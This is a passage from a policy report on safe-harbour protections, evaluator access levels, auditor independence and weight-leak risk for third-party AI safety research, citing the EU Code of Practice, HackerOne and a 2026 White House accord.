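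The promise would depend on researchers' conduct rather than their identity, so a copier who claimed to be doing research would still have to show that the work followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though its exact scope remained unclear. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, now offers companies a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to take legal action, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections.

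The statement covers only research that people report to the company while its programme is active. It also contains no promise to keep accounts open or restore them, so a researcher could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose access because of an automatic ban.

Research on copying is a borderline case. HackerOne warns that good-faith research may not include training or duplicating a system "to create a competing product or service". A university that trains a small copy to test a defence, and never releases it, doesn't fit that description, but its queries would still look like distillation to a detector. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company first when they are unsure.

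Researchers without such protection risk breaking a provider's terms when they test its safeguards. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its guardrails.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* calls a safe harbour a top priority for policymakers. The brief builds on the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal that Congress create a safe harbour for generative AI research as part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The law would protect researchers even from companies that had made no such promise, but it would not by itself give researchers access to log probabilities or full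 reasoning.

### What providers have agreed to allow

In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip the assessment if the model is already proven to be comparably safe to another model, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Adequate access can include the model's internal values, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards.

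According to Charnock and colleagues, the code requires companies to provide "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. They suggest that black-box access could suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in ability, and white-box access a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had less than a quarter of that time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

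Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't specify what an auditor may inspect, so a company could meet them by hiring an auditor with little more access than a customer.

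Audit firms want rules for their own profession. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors and discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services. Stricter rules would probably bring such firms more business, but their concern is reasonable because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

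### Who gets in and who chooses them

Access programmes can favour people with connections. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps, while other applicants may never get a reply. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers also plan their work around the access they expect. Some questions therefore go unstudied because the researchers who would study them never apply for access.

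One remedy is to let universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse. The provider would know whom to contact about suspicious traffic without judging every research proposal. But Longpre and colleagues recognise that a provider could still choose only a few friendly partners. Publishing the criteria, a deadline for decisions and the reasons for each rejection would make such favouritism easier to spot.

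The same problem arises when providers choose and pay their own examiners. Public companies in the US also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid certain conflicts of interest. AI auditors could work under similar rules, with a contract that lets the provider remove trade secrets from a report but not unfavourable conclusions. Government institutes don't depend on the provider's fees, but they still depend on its cooperation when testing is voluntary.

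Trusted accounts can also be used for copying. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. People copying Claude have often signed up through programmes for security researchers. Even an honest researcher can have their API key stolen.

Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because rival laboratories regularly recruit them. That is a good argument for letting auditors see as much as employees under the same controls, but not for sending out copies of the weights. If each person holding a copy had a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with ten people and 63% with 200. A provider can't recall a model once someone has published it, whereas it can cancel a stolen key and limit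 what the thief gets.
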